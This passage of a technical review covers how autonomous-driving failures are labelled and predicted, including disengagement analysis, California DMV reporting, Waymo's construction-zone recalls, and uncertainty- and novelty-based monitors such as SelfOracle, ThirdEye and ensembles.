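2. For each road user in the recording, the network generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead.
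3. The method estimates how probable the road user's actual position was, given those 1,000. If the probability is below 0.01%, the behaviour counts as out-of-distribution.
4. The "reason" for the disengagement runs from the first such moment to the takeover. If there is no such moment, the disengagement counts as casual.

In one example, a pedestrian whom the network expected to give way speeds up instead, and the reason starts at that moment.

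The designers used 2,843 disengagements from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. In the CARLA simulator, they rebuilt 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road and 100 in which an overtaking car cuts in sharply. For each type, they retrained the policy on fewer than 5% of the cases. To keep the retraining from fitting a single recording, they had the road users in some simulated episodes repeat the unusual behaviour before starting to react to the car. In other episodes, the road users reacted from the moment the behaviour would have started, so it usually did not recur.

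| Training method | Collisions, crossing | Passed, crossing | Collisions, cut-in | Passed, cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recording | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Reason starts at a random moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

The car passed a case only if it got through without colliding or getting stuck. DRARL's policy therefore got stuck in 18% of the crossing cases and 13% of the cut-in cases, so the method did not fully remove excessive caution.

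The policy hardly improved when the designers started the retraining scene at the takeover, and starting as early as possible did not give the best results. This suggests that the error usually came some time before the driver acted, and that a fixed window before each takeover is a crude label.

The evidence that DRARL can recognise casual takeovers is weaker, because neither test of this used a real takeover by a bored or overcautious driver. In the first, the designers treated 2,400 frames of normal driving as if a driver had taken over in each. The method found no reason for a takeover in 92.5% of them, or 99.7% when limited to road users within 20 metres. In the second, a simulated driver stopped for rubbish on the road that the car's perception software had missed. The method correctly found no fault in the policy in 94.7% of 600 frames.

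If a policy handles an ordinary left turn badly while other road users behave normally, DRARL will probably classify the takeover as casual. Using DRARL to clean a predictor's training data could therefore label real failures as safe. DRARL also needs the policy's training history, which an outside company building a black-box predictor would not have.

### What companies report in California

Companies with testing permits must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year, listing each time a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or "other concern", with the location and circumstances. The DMV's announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (February 2026) gives a total of more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, but no total for disengagements.

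Companies do not share a precise definition of a disengagement. What counts as a "concern" is partly a matter of judgement, so two companies could record the same event differently. The DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

The rules also exclude a lot of driving. Companies do not have to report tests on private roads, outside California or in simulation, or tests of systems below Level 3. They do not have to report disengagements in services that run under a deployment permit either, so the record can shrink as a company moves from testing to commercial service.

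In the same announcement, the California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with other measures:

- police notices of traffic violations by automated vehicles
- system failures that affect driving
- vehicles that become immobilised during driverless operation
- hard braking during tests on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph
- crashes and miles driven

The proposal defines hard braking as deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second that reduces speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h). Hard braking defined this way depends much less on a driver's judgement than a takeover does, but it can be good driving, such as when a child runs into the road.

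The DMV expected to finish the rules in 2026. Sierra Daily News has since reported that the updated regulations introduce broader data reporting. If the final text kept the proposed replacement for disengagement reports, the public series that began in 2014 will end.

### When no safety driver is aboard

A car without a safety driver produces no manual disengagements. It can still detect a fault and stop, which leaves a record much like an automatic disengagement. The other labels come from crashes and from people such as remote staff, passengers, police and road workers.

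NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing by Waymo, describes six events in April 2026 in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on June 25. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made changes to allow more remote assistance if a car enters such a zone.

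Waymo's next recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or injury.

Together, the two filings describe at least 24 entries over about seven months. That is a small training set, especially since five happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. None of the autumn incidents would have appeared in crash reports, and they wouldn't have appeared in records of hard braking or immobilised cars either if the vehicles simply kept driving.

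On November 11, the DMV ordered Waymo to stop both operating and testing on California's freeways (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). The DMV told ABC News that the driverless freeway service was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). It singled out three cars that had entered a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, despite restrictions and fixes made after earlier incidents. It also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a blockade on Interstate 280.

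The date of the Burlingame incident is unclear. The DMV dates it November 5, according to the Associated Press in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), but it resembles an incident that Waymo's recall documents date to November 9. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), so the date determines whether the incident happened before or after the update.

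Waymo told ABC News that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets and was working with California to resume it there. To do so, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Rivers reported that by November 30, Waymo had recalled 4,488 vehicles and was still working on a permanent fix.

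Little is publicly known about whether the cars, or any person, recognised the errors as they happened. In its filing on the spring events, Waymo attributes the Phoenix entries to a failure to recognise the closure signs. For the seven Bay Area cars, it gives two possible causes, a failure to recognise the construction zone and too much priority on avoiding other hazards, but doesn't specify which applied to which car. The November filing, as Wilkins quotes it, refers to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. In their statements to ABC News, neither the DMV nor Waymo addressed whether the cars detected the mistake after entering, or whether remote staff noticed it or intervened.

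## Can reconstruction errors and attention maps warn of lane-keeping failures?

A developer without thousands of recorded disengagements can train a monitor on recordings of normal driving. Stocco and Calzana trained SelfOracle this way to measure how unfamiliar the camera image looks. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how unusually the driving network responds to the image. Both tools warned of most failures in the simulator their designers used. In later tests, SelfOracle did better in bad weather, while ThirdEye caught more of the failures caused by faulty networks.

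### How SelfOracle turns an image into an alarm

SelfOracle is built around an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. It works in five steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on camera images from normal driving, so that it learns to rebuild images of that kind.
2. Compute the reconstruction error of each image. This is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, averaged over all pixels and colour channels.
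3. Smooth the error by averaging it over the last few images, so that one odd image doesn't set off an alarm.
4. Fit a probability distribution to the errors from normal driving.
5. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate, and set the threshold at the error that normal driving should exceed only that often.

For the fourth step, Stocco and Calzana used a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that covers only positive numbers. Two numbers, a shape and a rate, determine the curve. They reasoned that if each pixel's error roughly follows a bell curve, the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma distribution.

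In their example, the fit gave a shape of 15 and a rate of 392. The mean error is the shape divided by the rate, or 0.038. For an accepted false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the value that 99% of normal errors stay below, which works out at 0.065, or 1.7 times the mean. For a rate of 5%, it is 0.056. (One of the paper's formulas treats the second number as a scale instead of a rate. That would change the units but not the ratio of 1.7.)

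Suppose the tool averages the errors of the last three images, which are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.05. The second error is above the 1% threshold, but the average is 0.06, so there is no alarm. If the next error is 0.08, the average of the last three rises to 0.073 and the alarm sounds.

Reconstruction error averaged over the whole image responds strongly to darkness or fog, which change almost every pixel, and weakly to small objects. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pedestrian who fills 1% of the image and differs from the reconstruction by 0.5 at every pixel adds 0.0025 to the error. That is about a tenth of the gap between the normal mean and the 1% threshold.

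### The test in the Udacity simulator

Stocco and Calzana tested three networks that steer from camera images, including NVIDIA's DAVE-2, on closed tracks in the Udacity simulator. Each network drove two laps of each of three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations, at no more than 30 mph. One condition matched the sunny training data. The others added rain, snow, fog or a day-night cycle, or combined the day-night cycle with one kind of weather. The intensity of these added conditions rose and fell over 60 seconds, so the car met each part of the track in both mild and severe conditions.

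The table shows results for the best version of SelfOracle and for DeepRoad, an earlier tool for checking whether an image resembles the training data. All rates are based on counts of windows lasting about three seconds.

| Tool | Accepted false alarm rate | Recall | FPR, normal conditions | FPR, changed conditions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
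| SelfOracle | 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |
| DeepRoad | 5% | 33% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 12% |
| DeepRoad | 1% | 21% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 11% |

The paper's introduction gives SelfOracle a recall of 77%, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the table shows that it doesn't achieve both rates at the same threshold. The 77% recall comes from the looser threshold, at which 4.6% of normal windows set off an alarm. The stricter threshold nearly eliminates false alarms in normal driving but lowers recall to 56%.

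With one decision every three seconds, a false-alarm rate of 4.6% on a sunny day means a false alarm about once a minute. In changed conditions, there is one about every 25 seconds. At the stricter threshold, there is one roughly every 25 minutes on a sunny day and every minute in changed conditions.

Stocco and Calzana also qualify the six-second figure. PR-AUC hardly fell when they lengthened the gap between the scored window and the failure, but the weather in the simulator worsened gradually, so the snow was usually already heavy six seconds before a crash in heavy snow. The alarm may have detected the snow without indicating when or where the car would leave the road.

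The results depend heavily on how well the gamma curve fits. Stocco and Calzana also tried a network that predicts each image from the ones before it. Its PR-AUC was 0.329, slightly better than the 0.320 of the version in the table, so it ranked windows by risk about equally well. But its automatic threshold at the 5% setting was too high, so it caught only 10% of failures and raised no false alarms in normal driving. A plain autoencoder with one hidden layer, by contrast, caught 72% of failures, close to the best result.

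DeepRoad extracts features from the current image using an image-recognition network trained on ordinary photographs. It reduces these features to three numbers and measures how far they lie from the numbers for the training images. In changed conditions, it caught fewer than half as many failures as SelfOracle at similar false positive rates. The comparison is mostly fair, but DeepRoad's code was not public, so Stocco and Calzana wrote their own version. Their version compared each image with 3,000 training images, five times as many as the original used, and was slow.

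### The main objection

SelfOracle's autoencoder uses no information from the driving network. The two share only their training images, and one may generalise where the other doesn't. SelfOracle can therefore raise a false alarm on an unfamiliar image that the network handles well, or miss a failure on a familiar one.

In the table, SelfOracle's false positive rate more than doubled when the weather changed but the car kept driving safely, which is evidence of the first problem.

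An example from *ThirdEye* illustrates the second. A deliberately damaged version of DAVE-2, driving in sunny weather as it was trained to do, reaches a right-hand bend and goes straight on. SelfOracle's error stays below the threshold until the car has left the road, because until then the camera images show an ordinary sunny track.

### ThirdEye's attention maps

ThirdEye uses attention maps, also called saliency maps, which show how strongly the steering output depends on each pixel in the image. In normal driving, the map for DAVE-2 has two bright clusters along the edges of the lane. In an example from a few seconds before a failure, much of the brightness has moved to the background.

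If f(x) is the steering angle that the network computes from image x, the map is the derivative

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x.

An attention map's value at a pixel is the change in steering angle per unit change in that pixel's brightness. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 changes the steering angle by 0.02 degrees, the value there is 2. These values can differ sharply between nearly identical images, so ThirdEye uses SmoothGrad, which makes 20 copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps.

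Stocco and colleagues then tried three ways to reduce a map to a single score. Here hₜ(p) is the map's value at time t and pixel p, and N is the number of values in the map.

- The heatmap average (HA) is (1/N) Σ hₜ(p).
- The heatmap derivative (HD) is (1/N) Σ [hₜ(p) − hₜ₋₁(p)], the average change since the previous map.
- The heatmap reconstruction loss (HRL) is the mean squared error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving. It applies SelfOracle's method to the map instead of the image.

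The rest follows SelfOracle. The tool takes the mean or maximum score in a short window and raises an alarm if it is above the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution fitted to scores from normal driving.

The first two scores are hard to interpret. HA was based on the idea that attention is weaker and more scattered during bad driving. That would lower the average, but the alarm responds to high scores. The HD formula, as printed, lets increases and decreases cancel. If all the attention moved from the road to the sky without changing in strength, HD would be zero. The software may use absolute differences, since a gamma distribution doesn't allow negative scores.

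### ThirdEye against SelfOracle

The comparison used 71 one-lap drives by DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. In 21 drives, the researchers added weather effects, strong changes in light, or both. In 30 others, they added rain, snow or fog but kept the light of a sunny day. In the remaining 20, faulty versions of DAVE-2 drove in sunshine. The researchers made these versions with a tool that plants realistic development errors, such as wrongly labelled training data or a badly chosen learning rate. The 71 drives contained 349 failures, about two-thirds of them by the faulty versions.

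Stocco and colleagues scored one-second windows placed one, two and three seconds before each failure. They combined precision P and recall R in the F3 score, 10PR/(9P + R), which gives recall much more weight, because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm.

Taking the maximum in each window worked better than taking the mean, and HD and HRL tied as the best scores. Averaged over the three kinds of drive, HD had a recall of 99% and an F3 of 85%, compared with 86% and 57% for SelfOracle, also using the maximum. The paper describes this as a 49% improvement in F3.

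That figure is probably too high. For the drives with extreme conditions, the paper reports an F3 of 33% for SelfOracle, but its precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an F3 of 68%. The 33% is more likely a mistake, because almost the same value appears at every lead time and for both versions of SelfOracle, even though precision and recall vary. Averaging over separate conditions could explain part of the difference. Using 68% instead reduces ThirdEye's overall advantage to about 24%.

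ThirdEye's advantage was clearest for faulty networks. Three seconds before a failure, it flagged 100% of the windows, while SelfOracle flagged 54%. SelfOracle flagged only 3% when it used the mean, as in its original design. This supports the objection that an image monitor misses errors in familiar scenes.

The perfect score does not show that ThirdEye can predict when a failure will occur, though. The researchers set the threshold and counted false alarms on sunny laps driven by the healthy network. A faulty network may produce unusual maps throughout the lap. ThirdEye would then flag nearly every window, including those just before failures, and its alarms in safe stretches would not count as false alarms. The recall was the same at one, two and three seconds, which fits this explanation, and Stocco and colleagues attribute the steady results to the constant uncertainty of faulty networks.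 In the example of the missed bend, however, ThirdEye's score jumps only a few seconds before the car leaves the road. Counting the alarms on safe stretches driven by the faulty networks would show how typical that is.

### Learning steering errors from saliency maps

Three years before ThirdEye, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) used such maps differently in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They trained a predictor on the errors of PilotNet, the steering network in NVIDIA's DAVE-2.

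They trained PilotNet on 54,000 images from one front camera. For each image, they computed a saliency map and the difference between PilotNet's steering angle and the recorded one. They then trained a second network with the same architecture to estimate that difference from the map. A well-trained driving network makes few errors to learn from, so they used a weakly trained version of PilotNet to produce the examples. They also had to copy PilotNet's image-processing layers into the second network before training it, perhaps because a map contains less information than a photograph.

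An error of more than five degrees counted as a failure. The table compares the share of failures that the predictor caught with the share caught by the same predictor trained on camera images.

| Steering-wheel angle | Saliency maps | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 degrees | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60 degrees | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90 degrees | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most on fairly straight roads and not at all in sharp turns, where PilotNet did badly and its errors were easier to predict. The paper gives no false positive rate. A predictor that tends to estimate larger errors will catch more failures but also raise more false alarms, so this tendency may account for part of the 42%. The predictor also estimated the error for the current image, so it gave no advance warning. Mohseni and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest that the maps contain some information about errors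 that a small network can't easily extract from the image.

### The 2024 re-test

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, retested both tools on the same three sets of drives. Tonella and Stocco had helped to develop both tools, so this was not an independent replication. The retest corrected a flaw in the earlier comparison, which treated 15 frames as one second for every drive even though the drives were recorded on different computers at different frame rates. Using each drive's actual frame rate left 265 failures to predict.

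The table compares the two tests. Each figure is an average over windows one, two and three seconds before the failure. ThirdEye uses the HD score, and both tools use the maximum in each window.

| Cause of failure | Tool | Recall, 2022 | Precision, 2022 | Recall, 2024 | Precision, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme conditions | SelfOracle | 87% | 23% | 95% | 72% |
| Extreme conditions | ThirdEye | 100% | 30% | 94% | 19% |
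| Moderate weather | SelfOracle | 98% | 23% | 84% | 44% |
| Moderate weather | ThirdEye | 96% | 34% | 75% | 12% |
| Faulty network | SelfOracle | 74% | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Faulty network | ThirdEye | 100% | 69% | 95% | 43% |

Grewal and colleagues' results contradict the claim that ThirdEye is better in every condition. Over all the drives, SelfOracle had the higher F3, 75% against 66%. Its lead came from precision, since ThirdEye still caught more failures overall. The thresholds explain part of the change. Grewal and colleagues reported each tool at the accepted false alarm rate that suited it best on these drives, 1% for SelfOracle and 5% for ThirdEye, whereas both had used 5% in 2022.

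SelfOracle's results still differed between the two kinds of failure. It caught nearly all failures in extreme conditions, but three seconds before a failure by a faulty network, its recall was only 41%, compared with 91% for ThirdEye. The test again counted false alarms only on healthy laps in sunshine, so it did not penalize either tool for warning continuously through a snowstorm that the car was handling well. In the original SelfOracle test, which did count such alarms, precision never rose above about a third for the versions with useful recall.

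The re-test also measured speed on a computer's main processor, without a graphics card. SelfOracle took 12.8 milliseconds per image. ThirdEye took 105 times as long as the study's ensembles of steering networks, which also predicted failures better than either tool. The fastest ensemble took 2.5 milliseconds, so ThirdEye needed at least about a quarter of a second per image, too slow for a camera that records ten images a second. Most of that time is spent computing the attention maps. A graphics processor would reduce it, but a car would have to set aside computing power for that.

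### SelfOracle in traffic

All these tests used a car alone on a track. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) gave SelfOracle a harder and more independent test. They adapted it to Apollo, a complete modular stack from the Chinese company Baidu, and had it predict collisions with other vehicles in the CARLA simulator. One scenario had six vehicles following, cutting in or braking suddenly on a highway, and the other had five vehicles turning or crossing at an intersection. The drives varied the positions, speeds and timing of the vehicles but not the weather, so detecting fog could not help SelfOracle predict collisions.

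The task was to flag every frame in the three seconds before a collision. At a false positive rate of 5% of safe frames, SelfOracle flagged 31% of these frames on the highway and 53% at the intersection. At 1%, it flagged 8% and 24%. Its ROC-AUC was 0.78 on the highway and 0.90 at the intersection, well above guessing and above two standard formulas based on distances and speeds, which reached at most 0.71. So reconstruction errors contain information about danger in traffic, possibly because a vehicle close enough to fill much of the view is hard to reconstruct, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

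The share of collisions SelfOracle caught depended heavily on the scoring rule. At the 5% setting, it caught 97.3% of highway collisions if one flagged frame was enough. But a monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would do so about 95% of the time, because there were about 59 frames in the three seconds before each collision. When the researchers required ten flagged frames in a row, or half a second, SelfOracle caught 12% of the highway collisions and 44% of those at the intersection.

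Cheng and colleagues' own monitor uses the signals that pass between Apollo's parts, such as detected objects, planned paths and steering commands. At the 5% setting, it flagged 47% and 76% of pre-collision frames. When an alarm required ten flagged frames in a row, it caught 35% and 72% of the collisions. The monitor had the advantage of training on recorded collisions, which SelfOracle by design does not use.

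### Monitors built on pretrained vision models

Another line of work keeps SelfOracle's idea but replaces the autoencoder with a large vision model. Such models are trained on millions of varied images instead of the few tracks used to train an autoencoder, so their internal features may separate a familiar street from an unfamiliar one more reliably than pixel errors do.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan et al., 2025) compares four families of these models. The monitor uses an unchanged vision model to convert each training image into a list of several hundred to about 1,500 numbers. It then learns where these lists are concentrated, and classifies a new image as out-of-distribution if its list falls where they are sparse.

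Most tests used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, as the familiar data. The best combination paired Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, with a density model called a normalizing flow. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, it flagged 84% of images with unexpected obstacles on the road, including small objects that barely change an average pixel error. It also flagged 96% of real snow scenes but only 65% of real rain scenes. It detected simulated drops on the lens almost perfectly, so rain that only wets the road seems harder to detect than rain that distorts the image.

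These results measure the detection of novelty, not of driving failures. Like SelfOracle, the monitor also uses no information from the network it protects, which limits what it can detect. Keser and colleagues did test whether unfamiliar images cause more errors in a perception task. They took a network trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel as road, car, person and so on, and ran it on street scenes from India. Its score, which measures how well the labelled regions overlap with the true ones, was 43.6% over all the images and 49.4% over the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar.

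Unfamiliarity is therefore only loosely related to error. Discarding three-quarters of the images raised the score by only six points. In a separate test at the 5% setting, the same monitor flagged practically every Indian image. At that threshold, it would sound an alarm almost constantly on Indian roads, including on stretches the car drove well.

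## Does a policy's uncertainty rise before it fails?

Engineers can also measure the uncertainty in a driving network's output. In the Udacity simulator, the outputs of grouped steering networks diverged before nearly all failures. The same measure predicted BMW's disengagements only slightly better than guessing, and a related measure was just as weak on UniAD, the end-to-end planner.

### Two ways to estimate uncertainty

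A steering network normally outputs one angle per image, with no indication of how reliable that angle is. The two standard methods for estimating uncertainty produce several angles for the same image and measure how widely they spread.

Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step to keep the network from depending on a few of them. Engineers usually turn dropout off after training, but for Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network many times. Each run omits different units and gives a slightly different steering angle.

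A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained separately and from a different random starting point. The networks tend to learn the same answer where the training data leave little doubt, but elsewhere their answers depend more on chance.

If ŷ₁ to ŷ_T are the T angles and ȳ is their average, the variance is

Var = (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ȳ².

(The full formula for dropout adds a constant for noise in the data. It is the same for every image, so it doesn't change which images score highest.)

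Suppose five networks output steering angles of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 degrees for one image. The average is 3, the average of the squares is 9.8, and the variance is 9.8 − 9 = 0.8. For another image, they output −6, 1, 3, 8 and 9 degrees. The average is still 3, but the variance is 38.2 − 9 = 29.2. The car would steer the same way in both cases, but the typical spread (the square root of the variance) is 0.9 degrees for the first image and 5.4 degrees for the second.

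### How a network can be confidently wrong

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data can reduce it. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, give the example of a network trained only on highways that receives an image of a dirt track. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the scene or the sensor data. For example, more training data will not remove the uncertainty about whether a pedestrian at the kerb will cross.

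Variance across an ensemble mainly captures epistemic uncertainty. If a road forks, and half the human drivers in the training data went left and half went right, steering networks trained to minimise squared error will all learn the average, which points at the barrier in the middle. The networks agree closely, so the variance is low even though the steering is wrong. An ensemble can also agree on an error that all its members learned from the same faulty data.

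Some networks assign a probability to each of a fixed set of steering angles. These probabilities can be a misleading measure of confidence because they come from a single run with one fixed set of weights. Michelmore and colleagues point out that such a network can assign a high probability to an angle even when the image is very different from its training data.

For these networks, they recommend a measure called mutual information, computed from many dropout runs:

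I = H(average of the runs' probabilities) − average of H(each run's probabilities).

H is entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. For example, two runs might each choose between left and right. If one gives left a probability of 1 and the other gives right a probability of 1, their average is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each run alone has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If both runs give 50/50, the mutual information is 0. It therefore measures disagreement between runs, not uncertainty that all the runs share.

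### Crashes on a simulated track

Michelmore and colleagues trained two versions of PilotNet on 24,496 images from the Udacity simulator, where the car drove at about 15 mph. One version output the steering angle as a number, and the other chose among 200 quarter-degree intervals. A desktop computer kept up with the simulator's six frames per second while doing 128 dropout runs per image.

They first labelled 200 images by hand. A steering angle counted as unsafe if driving straight in that direction for about three seconds would take the car off the road. Variance separated safe from unsafe angles with a ROC-AUC of 0.64, and mutual information reached 0.77. The two measures come from different networks, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap.

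The researchers then let the car drive until it crashed, and compared the mutual information before crashes with that before normal driving. A threshold separated the two best three seconds ahead, when it flagged 73% of the pre-crash samples and 28% of the normal ones. They chose the threshold on the same data, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new drives.

The paper also claims significant changes up to five seconds before crashes. This is consistent with the five crashes listed, where mutual information peaked 1.2 to 5.2 seconds before impact. It first crossed the threshold 3.5 to 7.5 seconds before impact, but those crossings are weak evidence. If more than a quarter of normal samples exceed the threshold, at least one of the 45 frames in 7.5 seconds is likely to exceed it whether or not a crash follows.

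### Dropout and ensembles compared

Grewal and colleagues re-tested SelfOracle and ThirdEye as part of a larger study of dropout and ensembles. They used every method to predict failures in the same three sets of Udacity drives: in extreme conditions, in milder weather, and in sunshine with faulty networks.

They trained dropout networks with 5% to 35% of the units switched off and tried 2 to 128 runs per image. With more than 40% switched off, the car could not complete a lap. For the ensembles, they trained 138 networks and combined them in groups of 2 to 120. An alarm sounded when the highest variance in a one-second window exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold by fitting a gamma distribution to data from normal driving, as SelfOracle does.

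A dropout rate of 5% worked best, and using more than 32 runs brought no improvement. The table gives recall and precision at each lead time, averaged over the three kinds of drive. The study does not report false positive rates.

| Predictor | Recall, 1 s | Precision, 1 s | Recall, 2 s | Precision, 2 s | Recall, 3 s | Precision, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 39% | 95% | 38% | 83% | 34% |
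| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 81% | 97% | 81% | 84% | 71% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 81% | 98% | 81% | 88% | 77% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 67% | 79% | 60% | 64% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 25% | 89% | 25% | 82% | 24% |

The ensembles beat both older tools on the F3 score, which gives recall more weight than precision. The ensemble of five reached 90% and the ensemble of 50 reached 94%, compared with 75% for SelfOracle and 66% for ThirdEye. Dropout scored 76%, which is not a statistically significant improvement on SelfOracle.

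Grewal and colleagues report in their abstract that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms". This holds for the ensemble of 50 networks when predicting up to two seconds ahead. The ensemble of five had a precision of only about 42% in extreme conditions, so more than half of its alarms were false. Even the better results are based on little normal driving, because the researchers counted false alarms on one sunny simulation for each kind of drive, and they appear to have set the thresholds on the same simulations.

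Processing an image took 2.5 milliseconds with five networks and 17.7 with 50. Dropout was slower, taking 13.6 milliseconds with 32 runs and 46.9 with 128. The 50 networks needed 1.4 gigabytes of memory, far less than SelfOracle's 27.6. These times and the networks' memory use are low partly because DAVE-2 is tiny, at about 4.7 megabytes per network.

### Why the result did not carry over to BMW's cars

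Kuhn's ensemble may have performed poorly (a ROC-AUC of 0.635) because it measured the uncertainty of networks trained to imitate the car's steering, not the uncertainty of BMW's own software. These networks could agree on a steering angle while the real policy was close to failing.

But Grewal and colleagues also trained new networks to score images recorded while other networks drove. For the 20 sunny drives by faulty networks, healthy networks were therefore predicting the failures of a damaged one. The healthy networks' outputs may have varied because the camera view became unusual as the car drifted towards the edge of the road. If so, the variance measured how unfamiliar the view was rather than the driving network's uncertainty.

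Using the real policy doesn't solve the problem either. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, applied dropout to UniAD's planning component and measured how widely the end points of its plans spread. They tested whether this spread could identify plans that would bring the car within a metre of another road user. On nuScenes recordings, the ROC-AUC was 0.64, almost the same as Kuhn's. In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator of dangerous scenes, it was 0.50, which is guessing. (The simulator test covered only 14 scenes, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.41 to 0.63.)

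Xiong and colleagues also built ensembles of five planners, and again found that the spread of end points ranked collisions poorly. Their best ensemble score came from having the five planners vote on whether the planned path overlapped the predicted positions of other road users. It reached 0.82 for UniAD and 0.70 for a similar planner, VAD. The same overlap test applied to a single planner reached 0.79 and 0.72, so the ensemble added little or nothing.

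The definition of failure probably matters as well. Every failure in the Udacity recordings was a departure from the road, and the networks predict steering. A safety driver may instead take over because the car is braking too late behind a stopped lorry. On a straight road, five steering networks would all correctly output straight-ahead steering, so they would not disagree. This can't be the full explanation, because Michelmore and colleagues also looked at steering errors that would take the car off the road. They used the uncertainty of the network under test, and variance still reached only 0.64.

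Their 200 images came from the same collection of drives as the training images, which suggests that the change of scene is the most likely cause. Grewal and colleagues compared failures in snow, in darkness or at the road's edge with safe driving on a sunny, familiar track. A novelty detector could do well on that comparison without detecting anything specific to failure. BMW's failures and uneventful sequences both came from a mixture of weather, light and streets, so novelty is much less useful for telling them apart.

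Grewal and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In extreme conditions, the ensemble of five flagged every failure at all three lead times, as it might if it were detecting the weather. In milder weather, its recall fell from 100% one second ahead to 70% three seconds ahead. Kuhn tested as far back as seven seconds before a failure, which lowered his average further. A direct test would be to count the ensembles' alarms on snowy stretches that the car drove safely, but the study does not report that count.

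### Uncertainty in newer policies

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger link between uncertainty and failure. The researchers, from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Freiburg, trained a policy by having simulated cars drive among copies of themselves. The policy receives the positions of other road users and the layout of the road, so it can't make errors in interpreting camera images. Its uncertainty score combines the spread in its estimates of how well the drive will go and the mutual information of its possible actions.

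The researchers sorted 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by uncertainty. The share of drives that ended in a collision, a departure from the road or a failure to finish was 1.01% in the least uncertain group and 14.96% in the most uncertain. The ranking is useful for finding difficult scenes, although 85% of drives in the most uncertain group went well. Because the ranking covers whole drives, it does not show whether uncertainty rose before the failure or only once the car was already in trouble.

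Marvi and colleagues also converted the uncertainty scores into failure probabilities, which differed from the observed failure rates by 1.4 percentage points on average. This small difference is weak evidence that the probabilities can warn of failures. When failures are rare, a predictor that always gave the average failure rate would be useless as a warning but would also have an error near zero.

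Dropout can also make a policy drive worse. When the researchers added it to their standard policy, the share of drives that reached the goal without a collision fell from 99.29% to 98.50%. Their training method, which rewards half the cars for making their neighbours more uncertain, raised the share back above 99.29%.

Averaging uncertainty over a whole drive can hide a brief spike that precedes a failure. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) examines this problem in robot manipulation tasks, not driving, using vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In failed runs, uncertainty could be low at most steps and spike only briefly near the start of the failure, while successful runs sometimes had harmless spikes. The proposed method takes the maximum uncertainty over short sliding windows, much as Grewal and colleagues did,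 and gives more weight to unstable, rapidly alternating movements.

Some planners produce many candidate trajectories at once, which can be used to estimate uncertainty. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, which can generate any number of plans for one scene. In CARLA, a simple rule that used this uncertainty raised the driving score by 1.7%.

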